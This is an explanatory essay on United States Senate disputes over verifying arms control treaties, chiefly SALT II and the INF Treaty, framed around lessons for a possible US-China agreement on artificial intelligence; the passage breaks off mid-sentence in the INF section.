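# Verification disputes in United States Senate votes on arms control treaties, and what they imply for an AI agreement

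## How the Senate approves treaties and what counts as adequate verification

Under the United States Constitution, the president can make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent, so more than one-third of them can block it. Opponents of arms control treaties have often argued that the other side could cheat without the United States finding out. Senators made this argument against SALT II, the 1979 treaty with the Soviet Union on long-range missiles and bombers, which never came to a vote; the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles; the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, a worldwide ban on nuclear test explosions, which the Senate rejected in 1999; and New START, the 2010 treaty with Russia on strategic warheads and their launchers. They would very likely make it again about a treaty between the United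 States and China to restrain artificial intelligence, because much AI work happens inside buildings and computers that satellites can't see into.

### The two-thirds vote and the conditions on it

The president negotiates and signs a treaty, then sends it to the Senate, which refers it to its Committee on Foreign Relations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the committee may report the treaty favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or take no action. A treaty, unlike a bill, does not lapse when a Congress ends, so an unwilling committee can delay one for years. *START follow-on* (Isaacs, 2010) gives the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which negotiators finished in 1993 but the Senate approved only in 1997, in large part because Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman, opposed it.

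The final vote is on a resolution of ratification, a separate text in which the Senate consents to the treaty and lists any conditions. The resolution needs two-thirds of the senators present, but earlier votes on what to attach need only a simple majority. If all 100 senators vote, 51 can attach conditions, while the resolution needs 67 votes and so 34 senators can defeat it. The president, not the Senate, then ratifies the treaty, and he may refuse if he dislikes the conditions, as William Howard Taft did with an arbitration agreement.

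The attachments differ in whom they bind, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) explains:

- An amendment changes the words of the treaty, so the president has to go back to the other party and get its agreement.
- A reservation leaves the words alone but changes what the United States is legally obliged to do.
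- An understanding records how the United States reads an unclear term. The INF Treaty, for instance, let a country cancel an inspection because of *force majeure*, and an understanding could have said which events counted.
- A declaration states the Senate's opinion on some matter of policy.
- A condition, in the narrow sense, requires the president to do something at home, such as certify a fact or write a report.

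When the Senate consented to the 1991 START Treaty on strategic weapons, it set a condition that gave the president 180 days to list Soviet violations of five agreements alongside Soviet acts of compliance, and to compare their military significance. Hafemeister, who helped staff the committee behind that condition, complains in *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005) that the executive branch never really made the comparison.

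Ericson (1988), in *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, thought the label on a Senate condition mattered less than whether Moscow had to agree to it. In 1979 the Foreign Relations Committee's staff had advised that Soviet silence would count as acceptance of a Senate reservation. A group of Yale professors, including Eugene Rostow and Robert Bork, replied that international law on the point was unsettled. The committee sided with the professors and sorted its SALT II conditions into those that would remain domestic, those it would tell Moscow about, and those that needed Moscow's explicit consent. It dropped the scheme in later treaties, but the sorting still explains much of how the Senate bargains, because a promise that binds only the president requires no negotiation with Moscow.

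Two other committees shape the debate without voting on the resolution. The Armed Services Committee considers how the limits would affect American forces. The Select Committee on Intelligence can question the agencies in secret about what they can see. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, for example, the Deputy Director of Central Intelligence discussed the resources for monitoring the INF Treaty.

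### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring is the collection and analysis of information on another state's activities by intelligence agencies and inspectors. Verification is the judgment, based on that information, about whether the state is complying with the agreement. Enforcement is a government's response when it decides that the state is not complying, such as complaining, building up its own forces, or leaving the treaty. In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for Congress published just before the New START debate, Woolf (2010) puts the treaty's language ahead of all three, because clear definitions help analysts know what to look for. She describes the judgment about compliance as "essentially a political, rather than technical, process".

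An episode from the 1980s supports her view. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped the size of underground nuclear tests, and in 1987 six American departments and agencies split evenly over whether the Soviet Union had broken the cap. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA saw no probable violation, while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Secretary's office did. According to Hafemeister, the answer depended on one correction for the difference in geology between the Soviet test site and the one in Nevada. President Reagan charged the Soviets with a "likely" violation. President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, after Americans had taken measurements at the Soviet site. Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department, thinks politics drove the 1987 finding. His is a participant's account, but the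 reversal is a matter of record. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a similar reversal over the SALT agreements, in which the Reagan administration looked at the same evidence as the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations and rejected their conclusion that Soviet compliance was good.

Most monitoring relies on national technical means, a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts, which it would run even without a treaty. Treaties protect these systems from interference but never define them. According to SIPRI's 1985 chapter *Technology and politics*, both sides had reasons to keep the term vague. American officials feared that any system missing from a list would lose its protection. The usual American explanation for the Soviet position was that Moscow did not want to legitimise American listening posts in third countries. Moscow never accepted those posts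 as national technical means, which became awkward for SALT II when the United States lost its posts in Iran.

The posts were listening for telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper that two Ohio State University researchers wrote for a mock Senate hearing, explains that readings of fuel flow help analysts calculate a missile's range, its launch weight and the payload it can carry. SALT II limited payload, but the same signals also help to show a missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit, so the Soviet Union had a reason to hide them other than cheating. The treaty allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry except where encryption "impedes verification", and let the side running the test decide when it did.

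In an on-site inspection, one party's inspectors visit the other's facilities under rules set in the treaty. The INF Treaty was the first to use such inspections extensively on American and Soviet territory. Inspectors can confirm things that satellites cannot, but only at the places and times the treaty allows.

Before a vote, American intelligence agencies grade their confidence in monitoring each provision as high, moderate or low. The grades usually appear in a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgment that is generally classified. Because grades vary across a treaty's provisions, senators on either side can cite the ones that suit them. A grade measures the chance of detecting a violation, not how much the violation would matter. It also depends on which evasion schemes analysts think are worth considering. Woolf notes that in the 1970s and 1980s Americans worked through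 elaborate scenarios of Soviet evasion. In 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Foreign Relations Committee that a new treaty with Russia needed no detailed verification measures because neither side had an interest in evading it.

### "Adequate" and "effective"

In *Letter From President Nixon*, written in July 1969, Richard Nixon told his chief arms negotiator, Gerard Smith, that he would accept limits on American forces only if the United States could detect Soviet cheating "in sufficient time to protect our security interests". He conceded that "100 percent assurance" might not be possible. In *First Meeting of Verification Committee*, a White House memorandum from the same month, Lynn (1969) asked what would be "adequate" to maintain American strategic sufficiency, Nixon's term for having enough force to deter an attack. "Adequate" became the label for the decade's verification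 standard.

According to Woolf's summary, by the time the Carter administration was defending SALT II, adequate verification meant high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and offset it. The Mershon Center's paper defined it slightly differently, as detection that was likely enough and early enough to deter a significant violation. On that reading, the cheater's own estimate of the odds of being caught matters more than the agencies' estimate.

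The Reagan administration called this standard too weak and replaced it with "effective" verification. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union would break rules even when it gained no military advantage, and that ignoring such violations would hurt the United States politically. They therefore thought the United States should be able to detect these violations too. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), another Heritage Foundation paper, calls the new test "more stringent" and identifies it with an emphasis on on-site inspection.

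Officials later defined the standard in Senate testimony. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, told senators at the INF hearings that if the other side broke the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States would detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". At the START hearings in 1992, Secretary of State James Baker repeated this and added that inspections and the rest of the regime should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations", even if these did not immediately endanger American security. In *FMCT Verification*, an essay on a proposed ban on producing nuclear explosive material, Christopher Ford (2009) regards the two statements together as the nearest thing to an official test.

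Nitze's test is hard to tell apart from the standard in Nixon's letter, which it was meant to replace. Both require timely detection of cheating that matters. Woolf finds the two standards "quite similar" in practice, especially when officials were testifying for a treaty they wanted approved. On-site inspection let the United States see more, but it could not settle how much monitoring is enough. Even Dewey, who wanted the tougher standard, concedes that detailed inspection of a missile plant is "marginally helpful at best" if the Soviets run a secret plant somewhere else. The "effective" standard therefore demanded more of Soviet negotiators but was barely stricter as a test for treaties. Baker's addition did make the test stricter. It brought in the Reagan officials' worry about small breaches, so a senator could object to a treaty without showing that undetectable cheating would have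 any military effect.

Every version of the standard also uses the phrase "militarily significant", but experts applied it differently. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Dewey ranks it among the most serious Soviet violations. Hafemeister calls it a clear-cut violation with no military significance, since the radar could not have helped to shoot down American missiles.

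### Detecting and responding in time

All these standards make the same demand on time. Suppose that a state starts to cheat today. It gains an advantage only after some interval, $T_a$, when the forbidden weapons are numerous or ready enough to change the military balance. The United States needs time to detect the cheating, $T_d$, and then more time to bring its response into effect, $T_r$. Verification is good enough if

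$$T_d + T_r < T_a.$$

Detection takes longer than it may seem because it isn't complete until the government has reached a conclusion, which can involve arguments like the one in 1987. By Dewey's account, the Krasnoyarsk radar went unnoticed for about eighteen months because American intelligence did not know to look for it.

Responding to a violation also takes time, as the Nixon administration recognized early. *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT)*, its account of its preparations, describes officials studying whether the United States could take countermeasures soon enough to protect itself. Critics in the 1980s thought the United States was weaker at responding to violations than at detecting them. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* argued that Washington had failed to react effectively to Soviet violations since 1961. If that is right, $T_r$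 has no upper limit, and no number of satellites or inspectors can satisfy the condition. For Woolf, calling a treaty verifiable does not mean that the United States would act on what it found. Many treaty opponents did not make this distinction, and senators who complained about verification sometimes really doubted American resolve.

The cheater's interval depends on how many weapons already exist. Ford points out that China, with perhaps 200 to 300 warheads when he wrote, would not overturn the strategic balance by secretly making material for thirty more. In a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, a single hidden one would matter immediately.

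The interval also depends on how the state cheats. The Mershon Center's paper estimated that a major new weapon needed at least ten years from research to deployment, and that American monitoring had a fair chance of catching it at four of the five stages. Even with only a one-in-two chance at each, the weapon would go undetected through all four about 6 percent of the time ($0.5^4$). This calculation is generous to the monitors because it treats the four chances as independent, and a state that has learned to hide its factories is probably good at hiding its launchers too, so the ten-year estimate is the stronger part of the argument.

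A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the time each side needs. Suppose a treaty limits missiles, and American monitoring detects a violation twelve months after it begins. Officials take six more months to agree that it is a violation, and deploying extra American missiles takes another two years, so the response is complete 42 months after the cheating started. If the cheater needs ten years to design, test and build a new missile, the United States has six and a half years to spare. But if the cheater can move spare missiles from storage to hidden launchers in nine months, the same monitoring leads to a finding nine months after the balance has shifted, and the American missiles are ready two years after that. Better monitoring would not solve this problem, because even if the United States detected the cheating instantly, its response would take two years. The treaty could lengthen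 the cheater's path by requiring both sides to destroy their spare missiles. Alternatively, the president could shorten the American response by keeping missiles in reserve and production lines open, the kind of commitment that senators have asked for before they would vote yes.

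## SALT II and the listening posts lost in Iran, 1979

President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Earlier that year the revolution in Iran had closed two CIA listening posts near the Soviet border that had monitored Soviet missile tests. Senators who already disliked the treaty now had a specific objection, and some who wanted to vote for it began to hesitate. In July Joseph Biden, a Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, predicted that verification would be "the cutting issue" in the committee and later on the Senate floor, according to Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979).

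### Counting launchers instead of warheads

SALT II was to run through 1985. It limited each side to 2,400 strategic launchers at first and 2,250 later, counting missile silos, submarine missile tubes and long-range bombers as launchers. No more than 1,320 launchers could carry MIRVs, sets of warheads that separate in flight and strike different targets. Each side could deploy only one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). For two and a half years, a separate protocol also barred mobile ICBMs and long-range cruise missiles launched from land or sea. These terms required little disarmament. The United States had about 2,240 launchers and the Soviet Union would have to scrap about 250, according to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*, published before the signing.

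The treaty provided for no inspectors. Newsweek's *The Key SALT Issue* (1979) reports that American negotiators had asked for on-site inspection of missiles during the SALT I talks, but Nixon and Henry Kissinger settled for a promise that neither side would interfere with the other's national technical means. The negotiators therefore had to write limits that satellites and listening posts could check. Sidney Graybeal, who had handled compliance disputes with Moscow from 1973 to 1976, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in a closed hearing, later published as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), that American planners had turned from limiting missiles to limiting launchers around 1966 because launchers were easier to monitor. Satellites can photograph a silo under construction but not a missile stored in a shed.

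Because of this choice, spare missiles did not count. Gordon Humphrey, a Republican senator from New Hampshire who opposed the treaty, complained that the Soviet Union had more than 1,300 old ICBMs in storage outside the treaty's totals. In *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, Humphrey (1980) argued that these and other uncounted weapons could help the Soviet Union gain superiority without violating the treaty.

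Warheads were harder to count than missiles because satellites could not see through the nose cones that covered them. The treaty therefore counted launchers by missile type. Once a side had flight-tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher for that type counted toward the limit of 1,320, whatever it held. Monitors had to observe the test flights and work out which silos held which type, but they did not need to know what each missile carried.

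In November 1978 Soviet negotiators complained that they had trouble telling silos for the Minuteman II, which had no MIRVs, from silos for the Minuteman III, which did. The shelters that American crews put over silos while working on them made this harder. The United States said the shelters were only protection from the weather, but it stopped using them in May 1979, and the treaty banned any shelter that impeded verification. The two sides also recorded agreed numbers of each category of weapon in a shared data base and promised not to conceal weapons deliberately. They left disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission, an American-Soviet body dating from SALT I that met in private, usually twice a year.

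Limits on a missile's characteristics were much harder to monitor. To stop either side from passing off a new missile as an improved old one, the treaty classed an ICBM as new if certain characteristics, such as length, diameter or launch weight, changed by more than 5 percent. Soviet negotiators had wanted to be allowed to shrink a missile by 12 percent, but the Americans refused, partly because a smaller missile with modern components might be more lethal. Analysts had to study test flights to learn a missile's weight, which satellite photographs cannot show.

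### The SS-19 and other surprises

Senators judged these arrangements by what had happened under SALT I. One part of SALT I, the 1972 Interim Agreement, froze the number of missile launchers and forbade either side to convert silos for light ICBMs into silos for heavy ones. The Americans mainly wanted to keep the SS-9 out of silos built for the smaller SS-11. They could not get Moscow to define "heavy", so on the last day of the talks the American delegation unilaterally stated that the United States would regard any ICBM as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest existing light one. The Soviet delegation said it did not agree.

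The Soviet Union then put a new missile, the SS-19, into slightly enlarged SS-11 silos. The SS-19 was much larger than the SS-11, but its deployment broke no term that Moscow had accepted. Graybeal told the senators that limits on silo size did keep the SS-9 out, but that "no one should have dreamed" they would keep out the SS-19. Some in Congress had evidently expected them to. Graybeal recalled someone on Capitol Hill objecting that, even if the SS-19 was not technically a violation, it violated the agreement "as presented to Congress", a complaint partly against the American officials who had described the agreement.

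Senators could also judge from the SS-19 how long detection took. The missile first flew in April 1973, and the United States did not raise it with the Soviet Union until early 1975. Raymond McCrory, who ran the CIA's SALT support staff, explained that analysts had needed time to determine the missile's volume. Graybeal added that officials had then argued over how to approach the matter. $T_d$ in the timing condition was thus nearly two years for a missile that the United States had watched from its first flights, before it lost the Iranian posts.

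SALT II settled the dispute by making the SS-19 the dividing line between light and heavy missiles. John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat whom other senators consulted on verification, thought this repeated the old mistake. The United States had announced figures for the line, a launch weight of 90,000 kilograms and a payload of 3,600 kilograms, and Moscow had stayed silent. McCrory replied that the figures applied only to a new American missile and did not describe the SS-19. Humphrey later repeated Glenn's complaint more bluntly, saying the two governments had agreed that the SS-19 marked the limit without agreeing on how heavy it was.

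The SS-N-8, a missile on the Soviet Delta-class submarines, also flew farther than American analysts had expected. That undid part of the SALT I bargain, in which the United States had let the Soviet Union have more missile submarines on the theory that geography put Soviet submarines at a disadvantage. In 1975 American intelligence expected the Soviets to report that they were six submarine launchers over the threshold beyond which they had to retire older missiles. They reported 23, and further analysis confirmed the figure. American analysts had missed 17 launchers, in a category that was supposed to be easy to count, until the Soviets reported them.

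The evidence on the separate question of whether the Soviets had cheated was fairly reassuring. Melvin Laird, who had been Nixon's defence secretary, wrote in *Reader's Digest* that they had violated earlier treaties repeatedly and contemptuously. Graybeal thought Laird had stretched the facts. The one clear breach Graybeal knew of was the late dismantling of about 41 old silos, which the Soviets admitted before the United States complained. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, said that in every case the United States had raised, either the practice had stopped or new information had removed the concern. Both men were defending a process they had run, but they testified in secret to senators who had access to a classified account of each case. SALT I did establish that Moscow would exploit any term the Americans left vague, and that American analysts might take years to find out how.

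### What the Iranian posts collected

The two sites, with the help of satellites, had let the CIA monitor most Soviet missile tests. According to *Spies in the Sky*, the agency could determine a missile's length, diameter and launch weight, the measurements needed to apply the 5 percent rule. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that the United States had also lost part of a round-the-clock system that gave warning of tests. He dismissed moving the work to Turkey because the Caucasus Mountains would block signals from the early stages of a flight.

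In April Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said that the United States might have adequate replacement facilities within about a year. He also confirmed leaked CIA estimates that full replacement would take up to five years, according to *Doubt over S.A.L.T* (1979), a Reuters report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Jake Garn, a Republican senator from Utah, had charged that nothing could make up for the loss before 1984. These estimates are compatible because Brown and Garn were describing different levels of recovery. Brown meant enough coverage to catch any large-scale cheating, which was all that the "adequate" standard required. Garn meant getting everything back, and by 1984 a treaty that ran through 1985 would have had no more than two years left. An aide to Carter told *Newsweek* that the new arrangement "doesn't get it all back" but was sufficient.

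Brown's best argument was that a new missile needed some 20 to 30 test flights. He told the Foreign Relations Committee in July that it was therefore "inconceivable" for the Soviets to develop and deploy one without American monitors noticing. This was persuasive for an entirely new missile but much weaker for an old one altered beyond the permitted margin, because the monitors would see the flights but still have to measure what they saw. Glenn thought that Brown played down telemetry while the intelligence analysts were calling it essential.

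The Soviets had also learned more about what the United States could see. William Kampiles, a former CIA clerk, had sold them the technical manual for the KH-11, an American photographic satellite, for $3,000. Graybeal considered Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring one of the best deterrents to cheating, so by his reasoning the sale damaged verification even if the satellites worked as well as before.

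### The partial ban on encryption

The Soviet Union began encrypting its missile telemetry on a large scale in 1974. SALT II banned only encryption that impeded verification, and it did not specify which data verification required. Either side could challenge the other's practice in the Standing Consultative Commission. The United States had pressed for the most essential data to stay readable, and encryption was among the last issues the two sides settled before signing.

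Graybeal defended the vague wording. A precise list of the channels that had to stay open would have revealed to Moscow which measurements American analysts relied on, and could have encouraged Soviet engineers to design around it. A general rule left the United States free to challenge anything that worried it. But a challenge would carry a similar risk, because American officials would have to indicate what a test had kept them from learning, and so reveal something of what they could normally learn. Graybeal expected talks about telemetry to be among the most sensitive and dangerous compliance matters under SALT II, and warned against getting onto a "slippery slope".

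The loss of the posts made this worse, because monitoring required both an antenna in position to receive the signal and a signal that was not in code. Senators who wanted the old level of monitoring restored therefore needed both new equipment, which Carter could order, and a stricter rule on encryption, which required Soviet consent.

### Five percent against ten percent

American estimates of the volumes of existing Soviet ICBMs were reportedly uncertain by about 10 percent. Humphrey, arguing the critics' case, asked how the United States could then verify a 5 percent limit on changes from those volumes.

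Suppose analysts estimate that an old missile and its successor each have a volume of 100 cubic metres, and that either estimate could be off by up to 10 cubic metres. The true volumes then lie between 90 and 110, so the successor could be as much as 22 percent larger than the old missile ($110/90 \approx 1.22$) or 18 percent smaller ($90/110 \approx 0.82$), even though the estimates are the same. The analysts could therefore miss a change more than four times as large as the limit allows.

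This is a worst case because it assumes the two errors run in opposite directions. Analysts would use much the same satellites and methods on both missiles, and an error common to both cancels out. If they overestimated every volume by 10 percent, they would measure a missile of 100 cubic metres as 110 and one of 108 as 118.8. The ratio would still be 1.08, and they would correctly report a breach. Humphrey did not say how much of the 10 percent error was shared, and the objection depends on that share.

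Repeated tests would also help. If the errors were independent from one flight to the next, averaging over 25 flights would cut an uncertainty of 10 percent to about 2 percent ($10/\sqrt{25}$). This would improve estimates of launch weight, which analysts took from flight data, more than estimates of volume. But averaging works only if analysts can receive and read the data from most of the flights, and the closure of the posts and Soviet encryption had put that in doubt. Humphrey's arithmetic therefore overstated the problem for a monitoring system in good order, but was more accurate for the one the United States had in 1979.

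The treaty's rule on changes in missile size was a poor measure of military danger. A missile 8 percent larger than the treaty allowed would not have changed the military balance, and better guidance could make a missile more dangerous without changing its size. The rule mattered because it supported the limit of one new type of ICBM, which would have meant little if the Soviets could present several new missiles as modifications of old ones.

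### The Intelligence Committee's findings

In October the Select Committee on Intelligence published a short unclassified summary of its study, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979). It graded the provisions by class:

- Most of the provisions that involved counting could be monitored with high or high-moderate confidence.
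- Limits on the qualities of weapons were "a far more difficult task", but the agencies could monitor most of these with high to moderate confidence.
- Some provisions allowed only low confidence. The public version did not name them.

The first two grades held only "under current Soviet practices". If the Soviets changed how they operated in ways the treaty permitted, American confidence in the counts might fall, and several such changes together could make qualitative limits much harder to monitor. The committee expected the Soviets to press every ambiguity as far as they could and to continue nearly all their existing concealment. It also found that the Standing Consultative Commission worked when the United States was persistent, as when American complaints there halted an expansion of Soviet concealment. Overall, the committee found that the treaty improved American monitoring, since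 without it the Soviets could hide whatever they liked.

Each side could find support in the committee's report. The White House (1979) quoted its finding that the treaty enhanced monitoring and said that the Senate could vote with the issue of verification "satisfactorily resolved". But the committee had not said that the treaty was adequately verifiable. It left that judgment to each senator, according to Senate sources cited in Mohr (1979), *Panel in Senate Said to Question Verifying of Pact*. People in the Senate widely assumed that the committee had softened the text to satisfy opponents of the treaty. Garn had considered writing a minority report but joined the unanimous one.

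The omission was defensible, since that judgment is one of policy. Still, a unanimous report that both Garn and the treaty's supporters could sign was unlikely to change anyone's mind. Humphrey drew on a different passage, in which the committee found that officials had for a time withheld intelligence about possible SALT I violations from colleagues who needed it. He thought the main weakness was in analysis and enforcement, which better satellites would not fix.

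The CIA (1979) had already offered a more direct answer. In an unclassified August letter to Frank Church, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, CIA director Stansfield Turner wrote that the intelligence agencies could monitor most provisions well enough to be confident that cheating would not bring the Soviets a substantial strategic advantage. For the few others, he believed the Soviets would find that the risks of cheating outweighed the gains. That second judgment concerned Soviet motives, and a senator who distrusted Moscow had no reason to accept it from an agency whose ability to detect cheating was in doubt.

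### Glenn's two amendments

Glenn had been raising the issue since the spring. In April, while American negotiators were still bargaining with Moscow, he planned to propose verification terms in a speech at the christening of a Trident submarine. Carter persuaded him to drop them in a half-hour telephone call. By July he was considering milder steps, such as urging the Soviet Union not to encrypt telemetry and having the administration tell Congress whenever it took a complaint to the Standing Consultative Commission. He also wanted Moscow to give advance notice of all its ICBM tests, including those that stayed over Soviet territory, which the treaty exempted. With notice, the Pentagon could send aircraft, ships and satellites to the right places in time and recover much of the monitoring ability it had lost in Iran.

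On 25 October he put two binding amendments to the Foreign Relations Committee in a secret session. The committee rejected the first, which would have required the Soviet Union to agree not to impede American monitoring of the data that its test missiles sent to the ground. It then voted 10 to 5 against the second, which called for advance notice of tests, according to *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* (Guidry, 1979).

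There was a sound technical case for each amendment, and together they addressed the obstacles created by the closure of the posts and by Soviet encryption. Opponents objected to the procedure, because an amendment to the treaty would need Soviet agreement and might reopen the whole negotiation. The administration called such proposals "killer amendments". Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, had warned the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in July that renegotiation would at best reopen issues the United States had already won, and that at worst the Soviets would refuse to discuss changes. His testimony, in the committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), carried some weight because he had doubted the treaty himself. After the Iranian posts closed, he had withheld judgment on verification until experts briefed him in Washington. The briefing satisfied him that no violation large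 enough to affect the strategic balance would escape detection.

Glenn said he was disappointed by the vote but encouraged by the treaty's overall progress. His own vote would still depend on whether the United States could rebuild its lost capability, which he thought might happen in time for him to support the treaty that year.

### From the committee to Afghanistan

After Glenn's defeat, the treaty's path through the Foreign Relations Committee was fairly clear. A committee source told Guidry that Church had eight unshakable votes among the fifteen members, a majority of one. The committee sent the treaty to the full Senate with its report, *SALT II Treaty* (1979), dated 19 November. Some members attached minority views.

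The Armed Services Committee was more hostile. It held hearings on the treaty's military implications from July to October, according to its *Summary of Activities During 1979* (1980). In late November, opponents leaked a sharply critical 31-page draft report by some of the committee's staff. The draft had no official standing. Aides claimed that most members would endorse it, but Robert Morgan, a North Carolina Democrat they had listed as a supporter, said he would oppose it. The Washington Post's *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* (1979) treated the leak as a publicity success for the opponents.

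A new crisis in Iran and a crowded Senate schedule pushed the floor debate on the treaty into 1980, an election year. Robert Byrd, the Democratic majority leader, had endorsed the treaty in October after Carter gave him written assurances on new weapons. He had also predicted that a delay into the next year would probably kill it. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, and Carter asked the Senate to postpone the debate. The Senate never took it up, although Carter and then Reagan kept to the treaty's terms on condition that Moscow did the same, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, a historical summary.

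### How much verification mattered

Before the signing, Alan Cranston, the Democratic whip, counted 50 senators for the treaty or leaning towards it, 30 against or leaning against, and 20 undecided. Carter needed 17 of the undecided senators, and the opponents needed four. Doubts about verification could therefore matter even if they changed only a few votes, and Glenn's opposition might have led several undecided senators to oppose the treaty too.

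Most of the 30 had other reasons. The main charge against the treaty was that it left the Soviet Union with larger and more powerful missiles and restrained American technology. Henry Jackson, the Washington Democrat whom colleagues regarded as the Senate's leading expert on strategic arms, called it "substantially unequal" as well as unverifiable, according to a May 1979 press report (Papers Past, *Carter has uphill fight ahead over S.A.L.T. II*). Verification was not the deciding question for Barry Goldwater, the Arizona Republican who was vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee. After going through the committee's classified study, he concluded that the treaty was verifiable but said he would vote against it anyway.

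Goldwater's change of mind was part of a wider trend. By the end of July, Marsh (1979), in *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*, found that more senators believed adequate verification was possible. The argument was shifting to defence spending. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, wanted the defence budget to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms in return for his support, a demand that no improvement in monitoring could have met. In the autumn the debate turned to the Soviet army brigade in Cuba, and some senators said they would not vote for the treaty until the brigade left. Byrd then refused to schedule a vote until he had seen the administration's military spending plans.

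These disputes used up the months in which the treaty might have come to a vote. Verification had taken up much of the spring and summer, so it was partly to blame for the delay. It may also have kept a few votes in doubt, at a time when one Senate source thought the outcome on the floor "too close to call". But neither the Soviet brigade in Cuba nor the invasion of Afghanistan had anything to do with whether the United States could count Soviet missiles, and the invasion ended the treaty's chances before any senator had to vote. Time could also have removed Glenn's objection, though not those of Jackson and Goldwater. If Brown's estimate of a year was right, the United States would have had adequate coverage again by about the spring of 1980, when the delayed debate might have been nearing its end.

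## On-site inspection and the INF Treaty, 1987-1988

The next American-Soviet arms treaty to reach a Senate vote gave American inspectors access to Soviet missile bases. President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The most important Soviet one was the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In response, the United States had stationed 108 Pershing II missiles and 464 cruise missiles in five allied countries, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

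### Why a ban is easier to verify than a cap

According to the negotiating history in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), the two sides agreed in Reykjavik in October 1986 that each could keep enough missiles to carry 100 warheads, with none in Europe. For the Soviet Union, that meant 33 SS-20s. Gorbachev did not accept a worldwide ban until July 1987.

Dewey doubted that the United States could verify any INF agreement with confidence, but thought a ban would be easier to check than a cap. Finding a single SS-20 anywhere would prove a violation of a ban, while proving a violation of the cap would require showing that there were more than the 33 allowed.

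Suppose that American intelligence has a 1 percent chance each year of spotting any particular hidden missile. If the Soviets hid 300, the chance of spotting at least one within a year would be $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 percent. With only 20 hidden missiles, the chance would be about 18 percent, so under a ban, large-scale cheating is much easier to detect than small-scale cheating. If the Soviets hid all 300 missiles in ten tunnels, and each tunnel had the same 1 percent chance of being spotted, the chance of finding at least one tunnel in a year would be only about 10 percent.

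A cap would also have let the Soviets keep training crews on the SS-20, producing it and testing it, all of which could have supported a larger hidden force. The ban made each of these activities a violation.

A cap or a percentage cut also depends on knowing how many missiles each side has at the start. Dewey imagined that the Soviets had 800 SS-20 launchers while the West believed they had 440. After a cut of one half, he wrote, the West would expect 220 to remain, but there would be 400. His example understates the problem, because a cheating government would destroy only the 220 launchers the West expected it to destroy and would keep 580. A ban makes every hidden launcher illegal, although it does not reveal them either.

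The ban's weak point was the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty did not cover. The SS-25 and SS-20 had similar launchers and bases, and the Soviets had already converted some SS-20 bases to hold SS-25s. The missiles' first stages also looked alike, so a factory could make SS-20 parts while claiming to make SS-25s.

### The inspection system

Each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and support sites, with their locations. In 1988 inspectors visited the listed sites to check the figures, which became the baseline for later verification. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, explains that it could be very difficult to establish later quantities without an agreed baseline. Inspectors then watched each side destroy its missiles by methods the treaty described in detail, and returned to confirm that the sites had closed.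 They could use hand-held neutron detectors to tell whether an object contained a nuclear warhead.

Each side could also inspect listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The quota fell to 15 a year for the next five years and 10 a year for the last five, allowing up to 185 inspections over thirteen years. The United States later judged that a Russian ground-launched cruise missile violated the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). The inspection rights had expired by the time Russia developed that missile.

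Because of the SS-25, the treaty also provided for permanent monitoring at a factory gate in each country. American inspectors lived at Votkinsk, the Russian town where the Soviets assembled the missile, and checked what left the plant. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Neither group could search the rest of the host country.

Until August 1987, the United States publicly called for inspectors to have short-notice access to all relevant facilities. It had also demanded continuous monitoring of specified plants that produced, assembled, repaired or stored the missiles. According to Dewey, the administration withdrew these demands on 24 August, although the final treaty restored monitoring at the two factory gates. Under the original demands, Soviet inspectors would have gained the same rights in the United States, and Americans were already arguing about espionage and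 the property rights of private companies.

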